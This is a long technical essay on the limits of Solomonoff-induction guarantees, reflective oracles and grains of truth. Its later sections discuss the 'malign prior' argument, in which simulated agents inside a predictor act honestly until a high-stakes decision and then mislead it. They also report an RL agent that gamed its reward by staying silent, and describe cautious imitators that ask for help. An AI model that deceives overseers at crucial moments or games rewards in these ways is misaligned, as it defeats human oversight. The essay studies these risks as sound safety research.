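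The requirement is lower for an agent that knows how common unsafe acts are. If only one act in 1,000 is unsafe, about 1,000 of the million agents face one, and the requirement falls by 10 bits. The guarantee then holds only if the one-in-1,000 figure is correct.

The time needed to collect the evidence depends mostly on the quality of the tests. Suppose a safe act passes every test, while an unsafe one passes each test with some fixed probability. The table gives the number of passes each agent needs for a δ of 1%.

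| Chance that an unsafe act passes a test | One agent | A million agents | A billion agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 27 | 37 |
| 99% | 459 | 1,833 | 2,521 |
| 99.9% | 4,603 | 18,412 | 25,316 |

Going from one agent to a million roughly quadruples the number of tests, while using the worst test in the table instead of the best multiplies it by more than 600. If an unsafe act passes every test, as with a trap that can't be detected until the agent is inside, the evidence never grows and an agent that follows the rule never acts.

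### What waiting costs

Suppose that a million agents each receive a reward of 1/2 per step and each have a button. Pressing a safe button raises the agent's reward to 1 forever, and pressing an unsafe one cuts it to 0 forever. Half the buttons are unsafe. An agent can test its button, which takes one step, and an unsafe button passes each test with probability 1/2. The discount factor is 0.99.

An agent that cares only about its own reward weighs another test against a step of delay. If the button is unsafe with probability r, the test has an r/2 chance of exposing that, which saves a value of 1/2. The delay loses a value of about 0.005. So the agent stops testing when r falls below about 2%, which happens after the button passes six tests. Each agent's probabilities are correct and its decision is the best one for itself, yet about 7,800 of the million agents press an unsafe button.

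Bringing the chance of even one such error below 1% takes 26 passes. (The table's figure is 27 because it doesn't assume that half the buttons are safe.) The 20 additional tests make each agent with a safe button lose about 8.6% of the highest possible value. Across half a million agents, the loss equals the total value that 43,000 agents would get if they had the highest reward from the start. In return, the 7,800 agents keep their reward of 1/2, which equals the total value for about 3,700 agents on the same scale. If each agent's loss affects only that agent, the additional tests lose nearly 12 times as much value as they save.

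If one unsafe button instead destroys all million agents, they would almost certainly all be lost after six tests each. An error now does about a million times as much harm, so further tests are worthwhile until r is about a million times smaller, which takes about 20 more tests. The log2 N term in the formula therefore gives the right number of extra tests when one agent's error harms the whole population. Otherwise, a large population has no more reason for caution than a single agent, and accepting some losses may be better.

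If all the buttons are alike, one agent can press first while the others watch. This risks one agent instead of a million. If the button is a trap, the first agent can't recover, but the others can avoid pressing theirs. The approach fails if the harm spreads to the others or appears only after they have pressed too.

### Losses that add up and losses that end everything

The guarantees for prediction are useful because the losses from errors add up to a limited total. If a deterministic source has a 100-bit program, a guesser using M makes at most 100 mistakes. If each mistake loses one unit, a million such guessers together lose at most 100 million units over an endless run, and their average loss per step goes to zero. But if the first mistake is fatal, limiting mistakes to 100 doesn't protect the guesser.

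Two error rates show how far the two cases can differ. Suppose each of a million agents errs at step t with probability 1/(t + 1)², or alternatively 1/(t + 1), independently of everything else.

| Chance of an error at step t | Average loss per step if errors cost one unit | Expected errors per agent in a million steps | Agents left after a million steps if errors are fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(t + 1)² | goes to zero | 0.64 | about 500,000 |
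| 1/(t + 1) | goes to zero | about 13 | about 1 |

At both rates of decline in error probability, the average loss becomes negligible in the long run. But if errors are fatal, every agent eventually dies under the slower rate, because the error probabilities add up to infinity. Under the faster rate, half of the agents die, nearly all of them in the first few steps. After nine steps, 45% of all agents are dead.

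An agent that tries everything infinitely often can't have the faster rate. If the probabilities of its attempts at some plan had a finite sum, then with probability 1 it would attempt the plan only finitely many times. The sum must therefore be infinite, and if each attempt carries at least some fixed risk of destruction, the risks also add up to infinity. To have any chance of surviving forever, an agent must eventually stop trying such plans, and it may never find out whether one of them would have led to heaven.

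## Does the guarantee hold when predictors influence what they predict?

Solomonoff's theorem assumes that the data come from a computable source, but M itself isn't computable. If a world contains something that runs M, and its output affects the data, then in general no program can generate those data. The true source is then not among the candidates that M mixes, so dominance fails and the theorem doesn't apply.

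### A world that does the opposite

The simplest case uses two copies of M and one stream of bits. Both copies receive the same bits, so they always make the same prediction. A mechanism reads the second copy's prediction and adds the less probable bit to the stream, or a 0 if the two are tied. This produces Putnam's diagonal sequence for M, on which M's predictions are off by at least 1/2 at every step.

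The rule for this world can be stated in one sentence, but M can't learn it because none of M's candidates emits this stream. If one did, M would come to predict the stream's bits, and the mechanism would then have emitted the opposite bits.

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, wrote during the dispute over malign hypotheses in M that the guarantee covers only computable worlds, so it doesn't apply to a world that contains more than one Solomonoff inductor or depends on an inductor's output. In his example, someone uses a copy of an inductor to make all of the original's guesses wrong.

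The mere existence of a second copy doesn't break the guarantee. If its output never reaches the first copy's data, those data may still be computable. Wentworth also gives AIXI as an example because its actions affect what it observes next, but this is too broad. In a computable environment, AIXI's predictions about the results of the actions it takes still converge. They can fail to converge when the environment contains another AIXI.

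### When a prediction can come true

A correct prediction can still exist when the predictor influences the data. Suppose a public forecast puts the probability of a traffic jam at q, and drivers respond so that the true probability is 0.9 − 0.8q. A forecast of 90% lowers the true probability to 18%, but a forecast of 50% is correct. If the true probability changes continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast is correct. In the world that does the opposite of what is predicted, the probability of a 1 jumps from 1 to 0 as the forecast passes 1/2, and no forecast is correct.

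There is even an incomputable world in which M is never wrong, because the world emits a 1 with exactly the probability that the rescaled M gives it. So M can still predict correctly outside its class, though the guarantee no longer holds there. But M's prediction depends only on past data and its initial weights, and Solomonoff's proof does not show that this prediction will be the one that would come true.

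### A predictor that never becomes certain

Limiting the computing time doesn't solve the problem. A predictor that mixes all sources within some time limit generally takes longer to run than any of them, so a world that runs this predictor and reacts to it also exceeds the limit.

A reply to Vanessa Kosoy's argument about slow convergence describes a bounded predictor that may never settle, however much computing power it has. It has seen only zeros so far, but its data also reveal the probability it gave to a 0 at the previous step. One of its hypotheses is a program that outputs a 1 if that probability was above 1 − 2^(−10^10), and a 0 otherwise.

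Suppose the program is 1,000 bits long and so has a weight of 2^−1000. While the predictor's confidence in a 0 stays below the threshold, the program predicts zeros, so zeros in the data don't count against it. Once the confidence passes the threshold, the program predicts a 1 at the next step. The predictor must then give the 1 a probability of at least 2^−1000, which brings its confidence in a 0 back below the threshold. If a 0 comes, it rules out this program, but a variant that ignores the first k such occasions still fits the data and has the same effect, and specifying k usually takes few extra bits.

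The remaining doubt, 2^−1000 or about 10^−301, is far too small to matter in practice. Lowering the threshold to 99% wouldn't make it larger, because the program's weight would then be too small to pull the confidence back below 99%, and the next 0 would rule the program out. So a predictor that receives its own output as input may never become certain, but its errors in this example are far smaller than those in the world that does the opposite of what is predicted.

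### The grain-of-truth problem

Game theorists ran into the same difficulty with players who learn to predict each other. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that such players approach a Nash equilibrium in an infinitely repeated game, provided that each gives some positive probability to what the others will actually do. They called this condition a grain of truth. (In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε.)

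The condition is hard to meet, because a player's best strategy depends on its beliefs about the others, whose strategies depend on their beliefs about it. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small class of strategies that meets it. Two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect, and each strategy in the class cooperates until some fixed step or until the other player defects, then defects forever. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies it faces, its best response is also one of them.

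Adding tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, breaks this property, because the best response may now lie outside the class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that adding that response too may not help, because it changes the other player's beliefs and therefore its best response, which may again be missing. The class has to contain the best responses to beliefs about itself from the start.

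### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues found such a class that includes every computable strategy. They used a reflective oracle, which Benya Fallenstein and colleagues had introduced in 2015. A program can query the oracle about whether some program T outputs a 1 with probability greater than p, and T may itself use the oracle. The oracle returns "yes" if the probability is above p and "no" if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the answer can be random.

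Suppose T queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting a 1 is above 1/2, then outputs a 0 if the answer is "yes" and a 1 if it is "no". If the oracle always answered "yes", T would never output a 1, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering "no" would also be wrong, because T would then always output a 1. If the oracle answers "yes" with probability r, T outputs a 1 with probability 1 − r. The oracle is allowed to answer randomly only if T's probability of outputting a 1 is exactly 1/2, so r must be 1/2 and T's output is a fair coin flip.

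The repair therefore changes the world as well as the predictor. A program can estimate a prediction as closely as it likes by questioning the oracle repeatedly, but it can't react reliably to a comparison with 1/2 when the prediction is exactly 1/2. The oracle can randomize its answer at that point, so the outcome's probability can take a value between the two it previously jumped between, which makes a correct forecast possible.

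The new universal predictor mixes all programs that use the oracle. Some of these programs never produce their next bit, and the oracle assigns their missing probability to 0 or 1. A program with the oracle can then compute the mixture, so the mixture's candidates include worlds that contain the predictor. The mixture dominates all its candidates, so Solomonoff's bound on the expected total squared error holds for these worlds too, with w as the weight of the world including its predictors. Leike points out that an agent with this mixture has a grain of truth even if its environment contains other Bayesian agents of equal power.

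Fallenstein's proof that reflective oracles exist gave no way to construct one. Leike and colleagues found a program whose answers eventually settle on those of such an oracle. At stage k, the program has a table of approximate answers to the first k questions, which it checks by running the programs in those questions for k steps. It then looks for a larger table that extends this one, and goes back to a smaller table if there is none. Each part of the table changes only finitely often, but nobody can tell when a given part has stopped changing.

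Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, consider this an advantage over AIXI, for which no comparable procedure always settles on the exact next action. They also consider it a serious limitation that the agent still has unlimited computing power.

### From correct predictions to good play

Players who predict each other correctly may still not reach an equilibrium. Leike and colleagues give an example with matching pennies, a game in which two players each show one side of a coin. Player 1 wins if the sides match, and player 2 wins if they differ. In their example, neither player knows the rules or that the other exists.

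Suppose player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails, and player 2 always shows heads. Player 1 wins two-thirds of the rounds and player 2 wins the rest. Either could win every round by responding to the other's pattern. But if each has a dogmatic prior for its own pattern, both keep to their patterns forever, even though they predict what happens as well as the theorem guarantees.

The players do reach an approximate equilibrium if they know the game. The 2016 paper stated this as a consequence of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, but Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) say that the 2016 paper didn't fully formulate or prove the solution. Their *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* supplies the proof and shows that players needn't know that their opponents are Bayesian.

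In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the current round end up choosing each side about half the time. A player decides by asking the oracle which action has the higher expected value, and the oracle can answer at random only if the values are exactly equal. Dean Foster and Peyton Young had proved that small random changes to the payoffs prevent such learning, because the changes almost surely break these ties. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class doesn't allow arbitrary real-valued changes. The oracle can also restore exact ties through its choices about programs that never halt.

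That answers the objection within the theory, but the result then depends heavily on the oracle. All the players have to use the same one, and different reflective oracles can give different answers. Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption of a shared oracle critical and find it hard to justify when the players are people. They speculate that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

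Players who don't know the game have to explore more than a Bayesian agent would. Leike and colleagues prove convergence for players that use Thompson sampling, even if they start out unaware of each other. Late in the game, each player's strategy is very probably within ε of the best response available from its current position. As with asymptotic optimality, a player in a trap meets this standard easily.

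### Agents that predict their own actions

An agent could also treat its own actions as part of the data. M is a poor choice for this, because an agent that plans with M is harder to compute than any of M's candidates. There may therefore be no candidate that matches the history of its actions and observations.

Wyeth and Hutter apply the earlier results on streams in which only some bits follow a rule, treating the agent's actions as the other bits. Whatever the agent does, the rescaled M learns every deterministic computable environment, but the original M can fail even if each observation repeats the agent's last action. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would ever choose the actions that cause this failure, and they leave open whether rescaling helps when the environment is random.

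*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* constructs agents whose hypotheses are whole universes, including the agent itself. Reflective oracles work for this, but the paper also introduces an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, which is a mixture of programs that can query the mixture's own predictions. Like a reflective oracle, the mixture has to be consistent with programs that use its answers, and the paper proves that such a mixture exists. It is closer to Solomonoff's M than a reflective oracle is, because it doesn't give the missing probability of non-halting programs to either bit.

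One drawback is that all agents using the same inductor must share one prior, whereas agents with a common reflective oracle can have different priors. Another is that each program must limit in advance how many questions it will ask before its next bit. An agent can therefore plan only a finite number of steps ahead, though it can increase that number over time.

Self-prediction also changes how agents choose. Suppose two identical agents play a game once. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent that takes the other's choice as fixed will defect, since defecting earns it 1 more whatever the other does. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do compares 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates. Philosophers disagree about which agent is rational, but whether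 the predictions converge doesn't depend on the answer.

The table sets out the main convergence results. The first three assume that all the agents and their environment use the same reflective oracle.

| Result | Further assumptions | What converges |
|---|---|---|
| Leike and colleagues, one agent's expectations | The environment, including any other agents, has positive weight | The value the agent expects from its own policy approaches the true value, with probability 1 |
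| Wyeth and colleagues, known game | The game repeats forever, payoffs are computable, all moves are visible, and each player is Bayes-optimal with a prior that dominates the class | With probability 1, play eventually stays close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium |
| Leike and colleagues, unknown game | Each player is asymptotically optimal on average, as with Thompson sampling | The probability that a player is within ε of its best response approaches 1 |
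| *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, predictions | The agent's mixture dominates the true universe, which includes the agent | Forecasts of the entire future, including the agent's own actions, approach the truth with probability 1 |
| *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, behaviour | The same, and each agent plans optimally and gives every finite history a positive probability | After some finite time, each agent acts optimally given its beliefs, which are very probably close to the truth about what will actually happen |

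The last result is weaker than it sounds, because the same paper proves that in any environment, any deterministic policies, however bad, form an equilibrium of this kind under some beliefs. Each agent only needs a dogmatic belief that deviating would be disastrous.

### When one instance's error is another's data

When instances don't interact, each one's small chance of bad luck can be enough to show that almost all of them are right. When they interact, all of them can be wrong without any bad luck. Suppose a million drivers each use a copy of M to predict which of two roads will be jammed, and all the copies receive the same data. The copies make the same prediction, so the drivers all take the other road and jam it. Every copy is wrong every day, even though nobody designed the world to make them fail. With a reflective oracle that answers each driver's question independently, the drivers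 could choose at random and split about evenly between the roads.

A rare error can also spread when many instances see the same unusual data. Suppose 2^20 instances each watch a different fair coin, and after 20 tosses a public board shows the longest run of heads that any coin started with. As before, there is a 63% chance that at least one coin has landed heads all 20 times, in which case every instance sees that run. With the earlier weights, an instance that mistook the coin on the board for a randomly chosen one would give odds of 32,768 to 1 that it always lands heads.

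A run of 20 heads on the board would be only weak evidence of a two-headed coin for an instance that accounts for how the board selects its coin. Such a run appears with probability 63% if all the coins are fair and with certainty if any of them has two heads, so it favours "at least one coin has two heads" over "all are fair" by a factor of only about 1.6. A program can describe this board, so M can learn how it works. If the board instead showed the most confident prediction of any instance, the data would depend on M's own output, and the theorem would no longer guarantee that M learns to discount what the board shows.

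With a grain of truth, the union bound still applies, so any finite number of instances all converge with probability 1, and the limits on their total errors still hold. But each instance's true source now includes the other instances that affect its data, which can make the source far more complex.

Suppose a shared world takes 100 bits to describe, and each of a million instances also has its own 20-bit setting. If describing the settings together takes no fewer bits than describing them separately, the 99% limit on the number of steps with h of at least 0.01 depends on how many other instances influence each one.

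| Other instances that affect an instance's data | Bits needed to describe its source | Limit on the steps with h of at least 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| none (and its own setting doesn't matter) | 100 | 10,600 |
| 10 | 300 | 24,500 |
| 1,000 | 20,100 | 1.4 million |
| all the others | about 20 million | 1.4 billion |

These figures exclude the bits needed to describe the predictors' common program and how the instances are connected. Most of the increase would disappear with identical copies, because one description covers them all.

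The guarantee holds with probability 1 under the true process, which also includes the predictors. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that changing an agent's prior changes its actions, and so changes the true universe. A data stream that has probability zero when the agent has one prior may be certain to occur when it has another. If a million agents share a dogmatic prior, they may all follow the same bad policy, each correctly predicting that the others will too.

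## Could the rare errors fall on the decisions that matter most?

The bounds on M's total error weight every step equally, but some decisions matter far more than others. For a deterministic source with a 100-bit program, M's errors add up to at most about 69 over an endless stream. Suppose that one of the first million predictions has a million units at stake and the others have one unit each. The bound allows an error total of 69 to be spread evenly over these predictions, which gives an expected loss of about 138 units. It also allows one complete error on the big decision, which loses a million units.

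Bad luck is no more likely when the stakes are high. For example, a fair coin has the same chance of starting with 20 heads however much depends on the next toss. But M also gives weight to hypotheses that make wrong predictions only when the stakes are high.

### Right until it matters

Suppose the true source is deterministic, and a rival hypothesis makes the same predictions up to one crucial step, where it predicts the opposite bit. Until then, both give the data probability 1, so the ratio of their weights stays the same however many bits they predict correctly. If the rival's program is 10 bits longer, the rival has 1/1,024 of the true hypothesis's weight. Once the data have ruled out everything else, M gives the wrong bit a probability of 1/1,025 at the crucial step. Observing the correct bit then eliminates the rival.

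The table also shows what happens if a million instances each face a crucial step with a rival like this.

| Length of the rival's program | M's probability for the wrong bit | M's log loss at that step | Wrong guesses if each instance picks the likelier bit | Wrong guesses if each guesses at random with M's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits longer than the truth's | 0.1% | 0.001 bits | none | about 976 |
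| the same | 50% | 1 bit | depends on how they break ties | about 500,000 |
| 10 bits shorter | 99.9% | 10 bits | all million | about 999,000 |

How wrong the prediction at a step can be depends on the combined weight of all the rival hypotheses that err there. If 1,024 of them are each 10 bits longer than the true hypothesis, together they weigh as much as it does.

The most obvious way to write a rival program is to add an exception to the true one. This always makes the program longer, because it has to specify either the date of the exception or the kind of decision it applies to. Few dates have short descriptions, so exceptions at most dates get very little weight. To outweigh the true program, a rival would have to be a shorter program that predicts the same data.

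### Simulated agents with a motive

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, argues that M contains such rivals, and that they could have most of the weight when someone uses M for an important decision. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets out the argument in detail. ("Malign" here means that M's predictions may serve someone else's aims.)

A program's running time doesn't affect its weight in M, so a short program can simulate an entire universe for billions of years and print what happens at some place in it. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, which takes between 6 and 96 bytes to program, depending on the language. He guesses that about 16 bytes, with a range of 10 to 1,000, might be enough for a program that also includes a starting pattern from which intelligent life evolves and a rule for which cell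 to read.

Suppose the inhabitants of such a universe spread through it and discover that its laws are simple. They can then work out that M gives noticeable weight to programs that simulate their universe, and guess which part of the universe those programs would take their output from. They control part of M's predictions by controlling what happens there.

They would have a reason to do so if someone in another universe uses M to make decisions. They could simulate that universe, find out what data the predictor receives, and reproduce the data at the places where they expect programs to read. Their program then predicts well and keeps its weight. When an important decision comes, they can output whatever would lead the predictor to act as they want.

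Xu argues that a program can predict correctly and then switch without the switch adding to its length. The program contains only the laws of a universe, a starting state and a rule for reading the output. The universe's inhabitants come up with the plan to predict well and then deviate. Xu presents this as a reply to the objection that such a program must be longer than one that never switches.

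Their program could be shorter than the correct one, which has to specify where in our universe the data come from. Hutter estimates that locating one person takes about 111 bits. The simulated agents can work out much of that location because they care only about places where someone uses M for something important. Xu guesses that they would target between one universe in a million and one in a billion, and one decision in a thousand within those. Concentrating their predictions in this way would save about 30 to 40 bits.

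The agents might prefer to use their computing power for something other than the simulations, and civilisations with different aims might cancel each other out. Xu answers that a single simple universe might have most of the weight, or that a hundred equal civilisations could each act with a probability of 1%. The agents also have to guess where a program reads its output, because reading has no effect on their universe that they could observe. Every uncertain step reduces their weight. If only one civilisation in a thousand would carry out the plan, the reduction is about 10 bits.

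Xu suggests that the argument might not matter in practice because M is so hard to compute. Vanessa Kosoy disagrees in a review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. She thinks any sufficiently powerful learner is vulnerable to this problem if it prefers simple explanations, if its hypotheses are about its own observations, and if it can reason about which simulators might exist. For such a learner, "someone is simulating me" explains why it receives this particular stream of data, which the laws of physics leave open. She thinks limiting the computing time of the hypotheses wouldn't reliably fix the problem.

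### Does enough data remove their influence?

John Wentworth replied that the convergence theorem already limits such agents. In a computable world, M eventually predicts as well as the best program, so agents inside M can't keep distorting its predictions without losing their weight. M should therefore be safe if it gets enough data before anyone relies on its output. He added that nobody knows how much data is enough, and that the guarantee fails if M's output affects its data.

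Christiano answered that this isn't enough if some important decisions get no feedback and the agents can recognise which ones. The agents could then predict honestly everywhere else and deviate only on those decisions.

M's predictions about rejected plans can stay wrong forever, like an agent's beliefs about actions it never takes. If someone uses M to predict a plan's outcome and then rejects the plan, the outcome never enters the data, so a hypothesis doesn't lose weight for predicting it falsely. Solomonoff's bound doesn't cover these errors, because it adds up errors only on bits that M later receives.

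Wentworth accepted that feedback was a better framing of the problem, but he thought its main role was to provide information. If people can tell which answer is right for every kind of question that an agent inside M could recognise, they can include such questions in the training data, which makes feedback that arrives only after a catastrophe less important. Christiano replied that if mistakes can be catastrophic, someone has to find those questions in advance, because the first one they miss could be fatal.

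Random checks are a partial substitute. Suppose people check a random 1% of M's answers, chosen after M has answered, and M learns only from those. Suppose also that the correct answers follow a rule with a 100-bit program, and that M predicts only the answers, not the questions. M's expected total error on the checked answers is then at most about 69. Since these are a random 1% of all answers, its expected total error on all answers is at most about 6,900. This bound holds even if a hypothesis can recognise important questions, as long as it can't predict which answers will be checked. The bound doesn't help if a single wrong answer leads to a trap.

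### A sceptic's partial change of mind

Cole Wyeth, whose work on reflective oracles came up earlier, used to reject Christiano's argument. He thought M updates correctly on evidence, so if M assigns substantial probability to being in a simulation, people should too, and nobody is attacking anything. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), he explains why he now finds the argument more plausible.

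M's hypotheses describe a stream of data and don't assume that anyone is computing predictions from it. Any predictor in our universe runs on some physical device within it, but M's starting weights don't reflect this. They also allow for data from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, so an honest hypothesis needs extra bits to specify that the data come from a sensor on a machine. Simulated agents who are interested only in decision-makers save most of those bits.

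Both hypotheses have to account for our physics, so Wyeth reduces the question to whether the laws of the simulators' universe take more bits to describe than our predictor's location does. He doesn't think anyone knows whether they do.

The available guesses don't settle it either. The simulators save about 150 bits if we take Hutter's figure of 111 for the location and Xu's figure of 40 for concentrating on important decisions. Xu guesses that specifying their universe takes 80 to 8,000 bits. At 80 bits, their hypothesis is about 70 bits shorter than the honest one and almost completely determines M's prediction. At 8,000 bits, it is about 7,850 bits longer and has no noticeable effect.

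Wei Dai, another participant in the debate, suggested that simulators could run a trillion copies of our world, each with roughly as much weight in M as the original. Wyeth denies that a trillion copies get a trillion times the weight of one. If picking out one copy takes an extra 40 bits, each has about a trillionth of the weight of a single copy that needs no such label, so all of them together weigh about as much as that single copy.

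Wyeth still has many doubts. The simulators' universe has to be simple but produce intelligent life fairly early, since specifying a very late time can take many bits. Its inhabitants need enormous computing power and must care a lot about influencing other universes. They may also have to coordinate with rival simulators, whom they can't easily predict. The predictor must be able to reason about the simulators, or their threats and promises won't affect it. Wyeth also argues that moments with simple descriptions become rarer over time, so the predictor should eventually learn that nobody intervenes at such moments, though this could take many years. He guesses that M probably isn't malign in practice.

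That seems a reasonable guess, since all these conditions have to hold at once. Four conditions that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of holding would cancel the 40 bits gained by focusing on important decisions. But the estimates are so uncertain that the guess provides little security.

### What the error bounds exclude

In the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, one reader proposed a version of Solomonoff induction with limits on program length and running time, and said its bound on total error was a reason to trust it. Another replied that a hypothesis with goals of its own could also have a very small total error and choose when to be wrong. He offered perhaps $400 for a post explaining why the bounds would rule out such hypotheses. The first reader pointed out that the bound covers every prediction the method will ever make. The second agreed but said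 a few well-timed errors would stay far below the bound.

The bounds allow the rare errors to fall on the decisions that matter most. For a deterministic source with a 100-bit program, they allow up to 100 wrong guesses. They also limit M's total loss to 100 bits. M loses at least 10 bits each time it gives the correct bit a probability of 1/1,024 or less, so this can happen up to 10 times. If M sees the outcomes, simulated agents can't mislead it at every step or at a fixed share of steps, and they can't simply regain their influence after using it. But the bounds don't prevent them from using it on the 10 most important decisions.

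The limit is also much higher for a complicated world. If our physics takes 16,000 bits to describe, as Hutter guessed, the bound allows at least 16,000 wrong guesses. These figures are the same whether or not anyone intends the errors, so they aren't evidence that simulated agents exist or have much weight. They only mean that a bound on total error can't rule such agents out.

### Errors that an optimiser finds

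A rare error can also fall on an important decision because someone searches for it. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to get as much reward as possible, which can go badly if the reward doesn't quite match what the designers want. A common precaution is to keep the agent close to an imitator, a model that predicts what a trusted person would do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this precaution can fail even if the imitator is an ideal Bayesian predictor.

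The agent has a budget for its total Kullback–Leibler divergence from the imitator. Suppose the person would never press a certain button, but the imitator can't rule this out and gives pressing it a probability of 1 in 1,000. The imitator acting alone would press the button once in a thousand times. An agent that always presses the button has infinite divergence from the person, but its divergence from the imitator is only about 10 bits, since log2 1,000 is about 10.

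Their main theorem uses a rival model like the one that predicts correctly until an important decision. They take any model of the person and change it so that it behaves the same until some new kind of event happens, then pursues the highest reward. This adds Δ bits to the program, mainly to describe the event, the reward and the search for a good plan. Both models make the same predictions until the event happens, so the changed model keeps at least 2^−Δ of the original's weight. The imitator as a whole therefore gives the reward-seeking plan at least that share of its probability, and an agent can follow the plan while diverging from the imitator by at most Δ bits.

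If Δ is 20, the imitator has about a one-in-a-million chance of following the plan, but an agent with a budget of 20 bits can follow it with certainty. More training uses up some of the simple events but doesn't change the formula for Δ. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

An experiment with the language model Mixtral tested part of this. An agent played a teacher and received more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. Mixtral played the student and was also the imitator that the agent had to stay close to. When the agent could diverge from the imitator by up to 20 nats over a whole conversation, it learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and each empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Most of the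 divergence came in the first few turns, after which staying silent added little. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent stayed silent only some of the time.

A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a behaviour certain if the imitator gives it a probability of 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that the teacher stays silent like this in even one in 22,000 of the training conversations. GPT-3.5 rated the unmodified model's conversations above those of the 20-nat agents in about 89% of comparisons.

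The experiment supports the claim that an optimiser can exploit a simple behaviour, in this case silence, that a predictor can't rule out. It doesn't test whether plans with nearly maximal reward are simple in general. As the paper acknowledges, silence would be simple whatever the reward was.

### Asking when the leading hypotheses disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proposes a safeguard based on disagreement between hypotheses. If a rival hypothesis and the true one make different predictions at a crucial step, the imitator can detect this and ask the person it is imitating what to do. The answer also supplies the missing feedback.

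Their imitator starts with a list of models of the demonstrator, the person it imitates, and updates the models' weights whenever the demonstrator acts. At each step, it ranks the models by weight. It keeps a model if the model's weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number the designers choose. For each possible action, it then finds the lowest probability any kept model gives. It takes each action with that probability, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to choose.

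Suppose there are three models of a driver at a junction.

| Model | Weight | Probability of turning left | Probability of turning right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 90% | 10% |
| Second | 29% | 60% | 40% |
| Third | 1% | 0% | 100% |

With α at 0.05, the imitator keeps the first two models, so the probability that it turns left is 60%, turns right 10%, and asks 30%. With α at 0.005, it also keeps the third model, so it never turns left without asking, and it asks 90% of the time.

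A bad model can therefore make the imitator request help, but it can't by itself make the imitator act. As long as the true model is kept, the probability that the imitator takes an action unaided is never higher than the probability that the demonstrator would take it. The true model is kept forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its initial weight. This follows from Ville's inequality, because the true model's weight can fall below α only if the evidence against it exceeds w/α.

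For a 1% risk of losing the true model, α has to be w/100. To keep the same overall risk across a million instances, α has to be a million times smaller, by the union bound.

Cohen and colleagues (2024) suggest using this cautious imitator to constrain a reward-seeking agent. As long as the imitator keeps the true model, its probabilities are never higher than the person's, so any agent whose divergence from the imitator is within a given budget also diverges from the person by no more than that budget. If the person would never press the button, the imitator gives pressing it a probability of zero, and no finite budget allows the agent to press it. The agent may then have no permitted action and have to ask. Cohen and colleagues couldn't test this because they had no practical way to approximate the imitator.

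### How often it has to ask

An imitator that always asked would be perfectly safe and of no use. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that requests become rare. If there are A possible actions and θ is the probability of a request at a given step, the expected sum of θ³ over all steps is at most

A · (24/w + 12)/α³.

The limit is finite, but with two actions, a true model that starts with a weight of 1/1,024, and α at w/100, it is about 5 · 10^19. Dividing α by a million for a million instances multiplies each instance's limit by 10^18.

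In a simulation, the imitator did far better than this. It imitated a travel agent who chose restaurants for three fussy clients, and it considered about half a million models of her. It made about 487 requests on average over 32,768 steps, and no client left in any of the 20 runs. The theoretical limit for this case is about 10^50 if all the models started with equal weight.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that requests ever stop. If θ were 1/√t at step t, the sum of θ³ would be about 2.6, but the sum of θ would be infinite. There would be about 2,000 requests in the first million steps and, if they were independent, infinitely many in total. If all the models are deterministic and α is at most w, requests stop, because only finitely many models ever have enough weight to count and each request rules out at least one. But a wrong model whose predictions have matched the truth so far may make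 its first error at any later step, so in general nobody can know whether the last request has come.

Christiano raised a more serious problem in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Michael Cohen's 2021 announcement of the result. Suppose there are N equally weighted models, one of them correct, and N decisions. On one unknown decision, all the wrong models agree on a catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single wrong model disagrees with the rest. The imitator can't tell these cases apart, so it has to ask every time. The number of requests then grows like 1/w, where w is the correct model's prior weight, while Solomonoff's bound grows only like ln(1/w). If the correct model is a 100-bit program, that could mean 10^30 requests.

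Cohen accepted the example but thought it unrealistic, because most wrong models make mistakes early, so each request should at first rule out a large share of them. Kosoy sketched an algorithm that uses this when the models are deterministic. If the malign models start with a combined weight of at most ε, and the true model starts with at least δ, her algorithm needs roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ requests. With ε at one in a million and δ at one in a billion, that is about 1,000 requests.

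The result depends on the ratio ε/δ, and so again on whether a malign model can be shorter than an honest one. Christiano thought the ratio might well be 2^100 or more, because if a realistic model of a person has a trillion bits, it wouldn't surprise him if the honest version needed 100 more bits than a malign one. Cohen expected the honest version to be shorter, because a malign model has to work out the truth and also decide when to depart from it. Christiano replied that a program can be shorter than one of its own parts if it generates that part instead of containing it. Xu's simulated agents are an example, so Cohen's argument alone doesn't show that the honest version is shorter.

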